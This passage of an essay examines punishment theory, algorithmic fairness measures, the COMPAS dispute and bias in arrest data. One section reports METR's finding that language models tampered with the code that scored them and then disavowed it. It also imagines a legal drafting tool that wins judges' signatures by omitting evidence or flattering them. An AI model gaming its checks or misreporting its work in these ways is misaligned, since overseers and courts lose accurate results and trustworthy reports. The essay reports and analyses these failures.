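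Long sentences also deter less than their length suggests. Wang and Pei (2019), in *The Optimal Deterrence of Crime*, model drink-drivers who care less about a punishment the further off it is. In their formula, a sentence of length *τ* that starts immediately has a perceived severity of (*r*/*k*) ln(1 + *kτ*), where *r* is the unpleasantness of prison per year and *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1 per year, ten years in prison feels only about 3.5 times as bad as one year. A 10% chance of ten years then deters only about a third as well as the certainty of one year, though the average sentence is the same. This fits the view, which Becker attributed to people with judicial experience, that the chance of conviction affects crime more than the size of the penalty does.

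Wang and Pei also show what happens if the state ignores the offender's suffering. Making prison more unpleasant costs very little and deters potential offenders, so the optimal punishment under this assumption is infinitely unpleasant.

The target in the table is also disputed. An expected penalty equal to the harm does not deter crimes that are worth more than that to the offender. Another tradition holds that punishment should be high enough to deter. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, shows that both approaches are special cases of a rule that also accounts for the costs of changing the punishment. Under that rule, the right penalty may be higher or lower than the damage done.

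### Punishing the innocent

Each of these replies adds a bad effect that the cheapest-deterrence calculation leaves out. The obvious next step is to count every effect and choose whatever gives the greatest total welfare for everyone affected, including offenders. This is the utilitarian view of punishment, and the best-known objection is that it could require a court to punish an innocent person.

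The philosopher H. J. McCloskey described such a case in *An Examination of Restricted Utilitarianism* (1957). A town believes that a particular Black man has committed a rape. The sheriff knows that he is innocent, but framing him would prevent racist riots that would probably kill people. If there is an 80% chance that riots will break out and kill five people, doing nothing leads to four deaths on average and framing the man leads to one, so an official who only adds up welfare will frame him.

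John Rawls had already replied to this kind of objection in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955). He distinguished between justifying a practice and justifying a single act within it. Welfare may be the right test for choosing a criminal justice system, but a judge working within the system should follow its rules, which forbid punishing the innocent. To test whether a utilitarian would want different rules, Rawls imagined a practice he called "telishment", in which officials may convict an innocent person whenever they think it serves society. Officials could easily abuse this power. Nobody could tell whether a convicted person had been punished or telished, and everyone would have reason to fear being next. Rawls compared telishment to a shop where prices change at random and customers learn the price only after agreeing to buy.

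Stigler makes a similar point in economic terms, arguing that convicting innocent people encourages crime. Deterrence depends on how much more punishment a person can expect if they offend than if they don't. If courts imprison half of the guilty and one in ten of the innocent for ten years, offending adds four years to a person's expected sentence. It would add five if courts never convicted the innocent.

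Rawls's reply depends on people knowing about the practice. If officials kept it secret and used it rarely, it would cause little fear and might increase total welfare. Most people would still think it unjust, which suggests that their objection is not only about welfare.

The distinction between practices and acts matters for software. A system that applies the same code to every case is a practice, and its designers can assess all of its consequences before they adopt it. But if they instruct it to work out afresh what would produce the most welfare in each case, it could recommend convicting an innocent person, as McCloskey's sheriff would. They could prevent this with a fixed rule, overriding the welfare total, that the system must never recommend convicting someone the evidence shows to be innocent.

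### Equality by making people worse off

A total doesn't show how gains and losses are shared out. Researchers who study fairness in algorithms often measure gaps between groups instead, such as differences in how often a score wrongly flags harmless people, but these gaps can shrink without anyone becoming better off.

Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 harmless defendants, and a score wrongly flags 200 people in group A and 100 in group B for detention. The court could make these numbers equal by flagging 100 fewer people in A, 100 more in B, or 150 in each. Flagging everybody or nobody would also make them equal.

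Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why developers tend to change decisions in both groups. Developers usually look for the most accurate system that satisfies the equality requirement. A system loses the least accuracy when it changes decisions about people whose risk is least clear, and both groups include such people. Changing decisions only in group A would mean changing some about people whose risk is clearer. The most accurate solution therefore detains 50 more harmless people from group B, and nobody in group A gains anything from their detention. Some of the others it newly detains from B would have offended, but the court had already judged their risk too low to justify detention.

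Philosophers call this *levelling down*. Mittelstadt and his co-authors illustrate it with an invented system for predicting lung cancer that misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can help Black patients by reclassifying some uncertain cases from low to high risk, though this leads to some unnecessary scans. Eventually, reclassifying more of them would produce too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the developers can still close it by reclassifying some white patients from high to low risk. More cancers then go undetected, and no Black patient benefits.

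The three researchers found the same pattern in two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They ran Fairlearn's introductory example, which uses data on adults' incomes, under three different equality requirements. Each time, the toolkit narrowed the gap partly by improving results for one group and partly by worsening them for the other. They say this is a natural result of enforcing strict equality, not a flaw in the toolkits. Developers can easily miss the worsening because fairness reports often give the size of the gap without each group's rate. Earlier research they cite found that most fairness methods in computer vision had reduced gaps by detecting fewer true cases, on average, in every group.

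Levelling down is sometimes defensible. When same-sex couples were seeking the right to marry in Oregon, Benton County stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had ruled on the state's law. This protest helped to press for equal rights, and gay and lesbian residents understood it that way. Taking away an unfair advantage can also be right when people are competing for something scarce, such as college sports funding. Neither argument justifies jailing the 50 harmless people from group B, because doing so puts no pressure on anyone to treat group A better and frees nothing that group A could use.

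Mittelstadt and his co-authors recommend setting a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equality. A court could require that the score wrongly flag no more than 10% of harmless people in any group. Group A's error rate would then fall and group B's would stay the same. This loses more accuracy than setting both rates at a point between their current levels, and in a bail court that means releasing more people who go on to offend. The court would have to decide openly how many such releases it could accept.

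### Fairness rules that nobody would choose

*Causal* definitions of fairness concern what would have happened if something had been different. For example, a college might require that an applicant's chance of admission stay the same if their race had been different, allowing for race's effects on schooling and test scores. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) works out what happens when a decision-maker must obey such a rule and otherwise does as well as possible.

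The theorem concerns a group of people choosing an admissions policy for a college with limited places. They agree about which applicants in each racial group are stronger and about whether admitting any given applicant is worthwhile, and disagree only about how much racial diversity matters. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if all of them would prefer some other policy within the limit on places. For almost every possible population of applicants, this is true of any policy that satisfies one of several popular definitions of fairness. One such definition requires that applicants who would graduate have the same chance of admission whatever their race, and likewise those who would not. "Almost every" means roughly that a population chosen at random has zero probability of being an exception. The proof assumes that applicants' values to the college are spread out smoothly, without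 large clusters at exactly the same value.

The reasoning for the graduation rule is roughly as follows. Any policy that is not dominated has a cut-off for each racial group. Because admission rates must be equal among future graduates, one group's cut-off determines the others, and the number of places then determines them all. But the rule also requires equal admission rates among those who would not graduate. Since the cut-offs are already set, those rates can be equal only by coincidence.

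In a simulation of 100,000 college applicants, the policies that best satisfied each definition produced fewer graduates and less diversity than the college could have achieved by pursuing both goals directly. The college therefore admitted fewer people from the disadvantaged group these policies were meant to protect.

One result is more extreme. Suppose the college sees only race and test scores, and forbids race to influence its decisions through its effect on scores. In the example, the only policy that obeys the rule is a lottery that gives every applicant the same chance, and the proof is short:

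1. Find the applicant with the highest chance of admission.
2. The rule says that this chance must equal the average chance of the people they might have been if they belonged to the other racial group.
3. None of those people can have a chance above the highest, so the average can equal the highest only if they all have it.
4. If the applicant might have had any test score in that other life, everyone in the other group must have the highest chance.
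5. The same comparison works for every remaining applicant, so their chances must all equal it too.

If the college also knows applicants' ages, and race has no effect on age, it can base admissions on age but on nothing else. The result doesn't hold if changing someone's race would move their score by a fixed number of points, because the college could then correct for the difference. Nilforoshan and colleagues think this would be unusual.

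A parole board would face the same difficulty if race affected every item on a prisoner's record in an equally unpredictable way. A rule that race must never influence its decisions would then require the board to give all prisoners the same chance of release, whatever they had done. Someone who supports that rule regardless of the consequences could accept this result, and the theorem does not refute them, because it compares policies only by their outcomes. But I doubt many supporters of the rule intend it to give every prisoner the same chance of release.

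### What happens to values that an objective omits

Most of these examples share the same mechanism. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system whose objective covers only some variables will often push the others to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of this claim in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

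"Consequences of Misaligned AI" describes a model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase forever, and each has a lowest possible value. The person gives a machine an objective that rewards only some of the attributes. The first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its lowest value. Otherwise, the machine could still lower one of those attributes to get a higher score.

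That may not matter much if the lowest value is tolerable. But by the second theorem, the machine will eventually push the person below any given level of overall value, however bad, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and the world meets a condition called *compactness*. Loosely, this means that changing the world too much in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable. The theorem also shows that without this condition, some incomplete objectives would not have such bad results.

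As an example that meets the conditions, suppose a society cares about safety, *x*, and liberty, *y*, and the overall value is *x* + *y*. Its resources limit it to combinations where 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 64. The society tells a machine to increase safety and doesn't mention liberty.

| Safety | Liberty | Overall value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.81 | 8.81 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 5.9 | 2.10 | 8.00 |
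| 5.99 | −1.18 | 4.81 |
| 5.999 | −4.50 | 1.50 |

At first the machine does what the society hoped, and overall value rises from 8.81 to 10. After that, each small gain in safety requires giving up much more liberty. The machine keeps pushing safety closer to 6 without ever reaching it, and liberty falls without limit. Anyone who tested the machine only in its early stages would have concluded that it worked.

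Real punishments have a worst case, so the claim about unlimited losses applies only loosely to courts. The first theorem applies more directly. A bail court that counts only new offences would push liberty to its lowest value by detaining every defendant.

### Would a language model take the objective literally?

A natural objection is that this problem applies only to simple systems. If a judge asked a current language model how to minimise reoffending, it would not suggest jailing everyone for life, because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing that people who want less crime also want fair trials and a chance for offenders to return to society.

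The objection is correct about a model that only answers questions, but it doesn't apply to a risk score, which involves no understanding of anything beyond its inputs. It is weaker for a language model trained to do well on a measure, because training rewards whatever improves the result, whether or not the model could explain why that was a bad idea.

Making an AI system more capable doesn't necessarily help. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a 2022 study by Alexander Pan and colleagues, which found that more capable systems often exploited flaws in their objectives more, getting higher scores while doing worse at what their designers wanted. That study predates today's models, but in June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that leading language models were cheating on its programming tasks. Some tampered with the code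 that scored them instead of solving the problem. The models could recognise that the user did not want this, and disavowed it when asked.

Cheating is easy in programming tasks because the model can often access the scoring code. It may be much rarer in legal work, but courts could create the conditions for it. Suppose a company trains a drafting tool to maximise the share of its drafts that judges sign. The tool could raise that share by getting the law right, but also by writing confidently, leaving out awkward evidence or guessing what each judge would like to hear. All of these would look like success in the company's figures.

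### Keeping an objective from running to extremes

The most familiar remedy is a constraint, such as a legal right. In the safety and liberty example, suppose the society forbids the machine to let liberty fall below 4. Safety then rises to 5.58 and overall value to 9.58, which is higher than at the start but below the maximum of 10.

Liberty ends up at exactly 4 because the machine goes as far as the constraint allows. A limit written as a last resort can therefore become the usual result. If a statute caps sentences at ten years and a system is optimised only to prevent crime, it will recommend ten years for almost everyone. Legislators would have to set each limit at a level they were willing to see applied all the time. They can also set limits only for the values they remember to protect.

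Limiting the goal can still lead to extreme results. Suppose a parole agency asks for fewer than 50 new offences a year instead of as few as possible. A system that maximises its chance of meeting this target always has a reason to do more. Soares illustrates the problem with the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which keeps fetching water for a cauldron that is already full. If the agency expects 40 offences and they occur independently, it has about a 93% chance of staying under 50. Detaining enough people to lower the expected number to 30 raises that chance above 99.9%. The agency would have to tell the system what chance of success is high enough, for example by accepting any policy with a 90% chance and choosing among those on other grounds.

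Another approach is to give the system several weighted objectives. The threshold formula does this by weighing the costs of detention against those of crime, which stops the court from detaining everybody. But a small change in risk can still reverse every decision. If the threshold is 0.20 and 1,000 defendants all have a 21% chance of offending, the court detains them all, and at 19% it releases them all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem also still applies if the objectives leave out even one valued attribute. They modelled a content recommendation system with four attributes, and overall value eventually fell whichever two they put in the objective.

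*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes research on limiting how hard a system optimises, and on systems that infer what people want from the choices they make. The table shows why stopping early can help, since the machine did only good until safety reached 5. But the society could only know to stop there if it was tracking liberty as well as safety.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell include this kind of monitoring in their solution. In their model, a person regularly checks the results and rewrites the objective to cover the attributes that matter most at that point. Each step is an improvement if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how often the person checks. The process leads to the best possible state if the machine also leaves the omitted attributes alone and the objective at each step covers the attributes that currently matter most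 and least. If the machine might be wasteful, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

Parole does not fit the condition about speed well, because Louisiana counts returns to prison over five years. The system could have decided thousands of cases by the time officials learned that a new rule was doing harm. They would need quicker signals, such as the number of people held and officials' reasons for disagreeing with the score.

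A system could also stop and refer a decision to a person when it is uncertain, as Eckersley suggests. This would catch some of the hard cases, but the failures described here don't always involve uncertainty. A system designed only to maximise safety would have no uncertainty about what to do at 5.99. For it to refer that case to a person, its designers would have to build in uncertainty about whether safety is the right goal.

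## Can a risk score be fair to all groups by every measure?

A designer can make equal treatment of racial groups one of a risk score's aims, but there are several ways to measure it, and no score can satisfy them all except in two special cases. Researchers proved this during a dispute over COMPAS, the commercial score that Broward County, Florida, used when deciding whom to hold before trial. Critics and defenders of COMPAS drew opposite conclusions from the same records.

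### The dispute over COMPAS

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the ProPublica investigation that began the argument, compared two people arrested for petty theft. Brisha Borden, who is Black and was 18, had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend. The items were worth $80 in total, and she had a record of juvenile misdemeanours. Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS rated Borden's risk of reoffending at 8 out of 10 and Prater's at 3. Two years later, she had no new charges, and he was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse.

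One such pair proves little, because any probabilistic score will sometimes rank two people in the wrong order. The reporters' main evidence was statistical. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they obtained the scores of people arrested in 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new offences within two years, excluding traffic tickets. COMPAS scores of 1 to 4 are low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted everyone with a medium or high score as flagged.

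| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Flagged, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 45% | 23% |
| Share of future offenders missed | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people rearrested | 63% | 59% |

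Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS was almost twice as likely to flag Black defendants as higher risk as it was white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it missed a far larger share of white defendants than Black defendants. COMPAS does not use race as an input, but when ProPublica compared defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same later record, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to receive a medium or high score.

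Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS and is now called equivant, replied that the last row of the table was the one that mattered. A flag was about as reliable for one group as for the other, and a slightly larger share of flagged Black defendants than of flagged white defendants were arrested again. The criminal justice researchers Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel also defended the score, after checking that each risk level meant much the same for both races.

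Northpointe also objected to counting medium scores as flags. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that the gap grew when only high scores counted, with Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely as their white counterparts to be flagged. It also argued that a flagged white defendant was more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black one, because a flag multiplied the odds of rearrest by 2.23 for white defendants and by 1.61 for Black defendants. ProPublica's own table shows the opposite, because Black defendants started from higher odds.

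Later criticism turned to how ProPublica had built the dataset. Its records ended in April 2016, so it could not follow anyone scored after April 2014 for two full years. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Matias Barenstein, 2019) found that the newsroom had dropped such people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. Correcting this lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The error rates hardly change, since each is calculated only among people who were rearrested or only among people who were not. But with the same error rates and the lower rearrest rate, about 52% of flagged people would be rearrested, compared with 61% in ProPublica's figures. The mistake therefore affects estimates of how well COMPAS predicts rearrest much more than it affects the disparity that ProPublica reported.

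### Three measures of fairness

Northpointe and ProPublica calculated different rates from the same counts. Northpointe measured what share of the people flagged as high risk went on to reoffend, which is what a judge reading a score wants to know. ProPublica measured what share of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged, which matters more to a defendant who would not reoffend.

*Equal predictive value* means that the share of flagged people who go on to offend, called the positive predictive value (PPV), is the same in each group. *Equal error rates* means that each group has the same false positive rate (FPR), which is the share flagged among people who do not go on to offend, and the same false negative rate (FNR), which is the share not flagged among people who do.

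*Calibration* means that people with the same score have the same rate of the predicted event, whatever their group. COMPAS came close to this for Black and white defendants. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that among those who scored 7, 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants reoffended. Calibration is a property of the score itself, as *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out, whereas the other two measures also depend on where a court sets its threshold. A calibrated score can still have unequal predictive values. If most flagged people in one group have a 90% risk and most in another have a 60% risk, a flag is much more reliable for the first group, although each score corresponds to the same risk in both.

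### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when base rates differ between groups, the reliability Northpointe defended implies the disparity ProPublica found. To derive this, let *p* be the base rate in a group of *N* people.

1. The group contains *pN* future offenders. The score catches all but a fraction FNR of them, so it correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) people.
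2. A share PPV of all flagged people are future offenders, so for each one there are (1 − PPV)/PPV harmless people with a flag. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, *pN*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The group has (1 − *p*)*N* harmless people. Dividing the false positives by this number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first term on the right differs, so their false positive rates must differ. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of flagged people offend and the score misses 40% of future offenders.

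| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Future offenders | 500 | 300 |
| Future offenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Harmless people flagged | 200 | 120 |
| All harmless people | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The first group has more flags because more of its members will offend. If flags are equally reliable in both groups, the first group also has more mistaken flags. It has fewer members who will not offend, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

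A designer can choose which equality to give up, but the choice may have serious drawbacks. Chouldechova calculated that if flags in Broward County stayed equally reliable for both groups, and the false positive rate for Black defendants fell to the rate for white defendants, the score would miss about 70% of Black defendants who went on to offend, up from 28%. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the reliability of flags differ between groups, for example by setting a different threshold for each.

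The disparity matters most where a flag brings a harsher penalty. If a court gave 12 months to every flagged defendant and nothing to anyone else, then at Broward's error rates, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve an average of 5.4 months, compared with 2.8 for white defendants who did not reoffend. The gap would be similar among those who did reoffend, with Black defendants serving 8.6 months and white defendants 6.3. Chouldechova found that the difference in false positives persisted among defendants with few earlier offences, so serious criminal records do not account for all of it.

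In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a theorem about whole risk scores rather than a single threshold. They treated scores as probabilities and set three conditions. The score must be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people in each group who are given a score of 0.3 go on to offend. People who don't go on to offend must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who do. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the two groups offend at the same rate.

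The reason is short enough to write out. Let *x* be the average score of harmless people and *y* the average score of future offenders, the same in both groups. Then the average score across a group is *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*. Calibration makes this average equal to the base rate, so

*py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*

which rearranges to

*x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*)

The left side is the same for both groups, so the right side must be too, which requires equal base rates. The only exception is when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, because the left side then has no definite value. This is perfect prediction, with every harmless person scoring 0 and every offender scoring 1.

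Neither exception helps a court much. Nobody can predict crime perfectly. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score meets all three conditions, but a judge learns nothing from it about any particular defendant. Approximate fairness doesn't avoid the problem either, because Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

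### What equal error rates would cost

Corbett-Davies and his co-authors estimated what a court would lose by equalising false positive rates. They used data on 3,377 of the Broward defendants to build a model that predicted who would be rearrested for a violent crime within two years. The model was slightly more accurate than COMPAS. They then compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants.

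The rule that prevented the most violent crime applied the same risk threshold to everyone. It detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not later commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Equalising these last two rates required a higher threshold for Black defendants and a lower one for white defendants.

| Requirement | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime |
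|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

These figures come from a simulation that fixed the number of detainees and counted crime by arrests. They would differ in a county with a different jail capacity or different patterns of risk. The table also leaves out the benefit of equalising the rates, which is that some harmless Black defendants would avoid jail. Part of the change would be levelling down, however, because it would jail some white defendants whom the single threshold would release. Whether the change is worth 7% more violent crime depends on the values *a* and *b* that a court assigns to its two kinds of mistake.

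Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, add that victims of violent crime usually know the offender. Black communities would therefore suffer much of the resulting crime if a court released riskier Black defendants. But they would also get back people whom the court would otherwise have jailed needlessly, so the added crime doesn't settle the matter by itself. United States law is another obstacle, because courts are suspicious of government decisions that explicitly depend on race.

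### Do unequal error rates show that a score is unfair?

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that equal predictive value is the wrong test. It ensures that a score means the same thing for each group, which matters for what a judge should believe about a defendant, but Hellman argues that fairness usually concerns how people act. She instead compares the number of false positives with the number of false negatives. A court that accepts many wrongful detentions to avoid one wrongful release in one group, but only a few in another, may be giving the first group's liberty less weight. Among Black defendants, COMPAS flagged about 15 people who did not reoffend for every ten future offenders it missed, compared with about eight for every ten among white defendants. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness but does not claim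 that it is unfair in itself.

Corbett-Davies and his co-authors describe a case that supports her suspicion, although they draw a different lesson from it. An official wants to release every white defendant. In both groups 20% of people would reoffend, and the official detains anyone whose estimated risk is above 30%. For Black defendants he uses criminal records to assign risks of 10%, 20% or 40%. For white defendants he ignores the records and assigns everyone 20%. The score is calibrated and the threshold is the same for both races, yet he detains no white defendants.

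Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and the score gives 400 of the Black defendants a 10% risk of reoffending, 400 a 20% risk and 200 a 40% risk. The official detains the last 200, of whom 120 would not have reoffended. His false positive rate is 15% for Black defendants and zero for white defendants. A calibration check would not reveal the trick, but the error rates would raise questions for anyone who looked at them. This can also happen unintentionally. A bank that estimates risk from an applicant's neighbourhood alone may have a perfectly calibrated score and still refuse loans to people with good credit who live in poor areas.

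The philosopher Brian Hedden, however, used an example with coins in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) to argue that a perfectly fair prediction can have unequal error rates. In a simplified version with different numbers, two rooms each contain 100 people, and each person holds a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads. In room A, 80 coins have a 60% chance and 20 have a 40% chance. In room B, 20 coins have a 60% chance and 80 have a 40% chance. A forecaster reads each label and predicts heads for the 60% coins and tails for the others.

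| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins predicted to land heads | 80 | 20 |
| Of these, expected tails (false positives) | 32 | 8 |
| All expected tails | 44 | 56 |
| False positive rate | 73% | 14% |
| Expected heads the forecaster misses (false negatives) | 8 | 32 |

The false positive rates differ widely between the two rooms. So does the ratio Hellman compares, with four false positives for each false negative in room A and one false positive for every four false negatives in room B. But the forecaster has used everything there is to know about each coin and would make the same prediction about it in either room, so no one in room A seems to have grounds for complaint. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates do not make a prediction unfair, and that calibration is the only one of the usual statistical measures that fairness might require.

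Corbett-Davies and Goel reach a similar view for a different reason. A group's error rate depends on how many of its members are far above or far below the threshold, so error rates can differ between groups even when a court holds them to the same standard. They recommend that a court estimate risk as accurately as it can and then apply one threshold to everyone. On this view, the impossibility theorems are less troubling than they look, because they mostly rule out combinations of measures that were never good tests of fairness.

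The coins show that unequal error rates can't prove unfairness, but the rates can still be evidence of it. Unlike the coins, defendants have no labels giving their exact risk. Someone has to estimate it, perhaps carelessly or dishonestly, and usually from arrests, which are an imperfect record of crime. The official who ignored white defendants' records would pass a check for calibration, but the gap in his error rates would give an investigator a reason to find out what information he had left out.

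Among defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged as high risk, a gap that can arise even when nobody has cheated. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of fairness reflect the interests of whoever makes the decision, and that researchers should look instead at how automated decisions affect people's welfare. That means looking at what a flag does to the person flagged. Chouldechova mentions a federal score that officials use to plan support for people after conviction. A false positive there may give someone unnecessary help, which is much easier to justify than unnecessary jail.

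### Judges face the same conflict

Replacing COMPAS with a judge may have other advantages, but it won't remove the conflict between fairness measures. Chouldechova's formula uses only counts of people, and Kleinberg and his co-authors say that their result applies equally to human decision-makers. A bail judge who detains some defendants and releases others has a predictive value and two error rates, whether or not anyone calculates them. If 60% of the people she detains in each group would have offended, and the groups have different base rates, her two error rates cannot both be equal across the groups.

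An experiment found the same pattern in human predictions. Flores and colleagues had defended risk scores partly because statistical tools tend to predict better than professionals do. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS against people with no training. They recruited participants online and showed them short descriptions of Broward defendants, with details such as age, sex, current charge and earlier offences. The participants' pooled predictions were right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well. The participants did not see the defendants' race, but they still wrongly predicted reoffending for about 37% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 27% of the white defendants who did not.

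In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that Dressel and Farid had described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, when most of those items assess a person's needs and don't affect the risk score. It also objected that they had not validated their results on an independent sample. The company is right about the inputs, but that doesn't explain why the score predicted reoffending no better than two facts about a defendant.

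A more serious reply came from Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). They repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, then changed the conditions. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether they were right. Judges rarely get such quick feedback, and without it people did worse than statistical models. The models also outperformed people when both had more information about each defendant, and in all three of the other datasets that Lin and colleagues examined. The original finding is best read as a result about one score and one small set of facts, and it gives little reason to expect judges to match a good statistical model.

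### Some scores are fairer than others

When base rates differ between groups, every realistic risk score fails some measure of fairness, but scores can still differ in how unfair they are. The theorems don't establish how badly a particular score fails or whether it had to fail in that way.

In Broward County, COMPAS overstated women's risk of reoffending relative to men's. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that fewer than half of the women who scored 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A woman with a score of 7 was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a score of 5, so a court using one threshold for both sexes would have detained some women who were less risky than men it released. This disparity was mathematically avoidable. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward did not use, and Wisconsin's supreme court has accepted scores that take sex into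 account. However, fixing the problem this way means using sex in the score, and many people would like scores to ignore it.

COMPAS was well calibrated for Black and white defendants but not for Hispanic defendants. In *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), Melissa Hamilton used ProPublica's data to compare this group with other defendants and found that COMPAS overpredicted the group's risk.

The conflict also harms far fewer people when the score is more accurate. In the example with base rates of 50% and 30%, a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 gave false positive rates of 40% and 17%. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, those rates would be 10% and about 4%. A harmless person in the first group would still be more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the second, but the number of harmless people flagged across both groups would fall from 320 to 80. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS was close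 to the less accurate score, with a PPV of 0.61 and an FNR of 0.37.

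## How does biased data change the decision?

The figures on both sides of the COMPAS dispute came from arrest records, which can distort a score in several ways. Police miss many offences, and may miss more in one group than another. The same entry on two people's records can reflect very different behaviour. If a judge detains a defendant, the court can't learn what they would have done after release. When police act on a prediction, they change what they record later.

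### Arrests in place of offences

Developers train a score to predict a *label*, a recorded outcome such as rearrest. Suppose that groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, that 200 people in each group will commit an offence, and that police will arrest 100 of these offenders in A and 50 in B. A score that predicts arrest correctly will give A an average risk of 10% and B an average risk of 5%. If the court knew nothing else about these people and detained those with a risk above 8%, it would detain everyone in A and release everyone in B, although the two groups are equally likely to offend.

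A fairness check based on the same arrest records can't detect this. A score that flagged exactly the 100 people in A and the 50 in B whom police will arrest would make no mistakes when checked against arrests. It would therefore pass every fairness test at once, which only a perfect score can do when base rates differ. But it would still miss half of the future offenders in A and three-quarters of those in B.

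Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by counting only arrests for violent crime. American police are more likely to arrest people from racial minorities for drug and traffic offences, which officers often find by looking for them. Police have much less choice about whether to arrest someone for a violent attack. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) checked whether arrests for violent crime are a reliable label. They used about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, and each person was either Black or white.

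| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

A score trained on these arrests would tend to understate the risk posed by Black offenders relative to white ones, the opposite of what critics of risk scores usually fear. It would also understate the risk posed by rapists relative to people who commit assaults, because few rapes lead to an arrest.

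Most of the racial gap in arrest rates comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, Tennessee, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for half of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide rate for Black offenders much more than the rate for white offenders.

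A statewide score used in court would reflect this difference. If two people each have a 30% chance of committing an assault that police hear about, the one in Nashville has about a 16% chance of arrest and the one in Memphis about 8%. A score that predicts arrest well would therefore rate the person in Nashville twice as risky.

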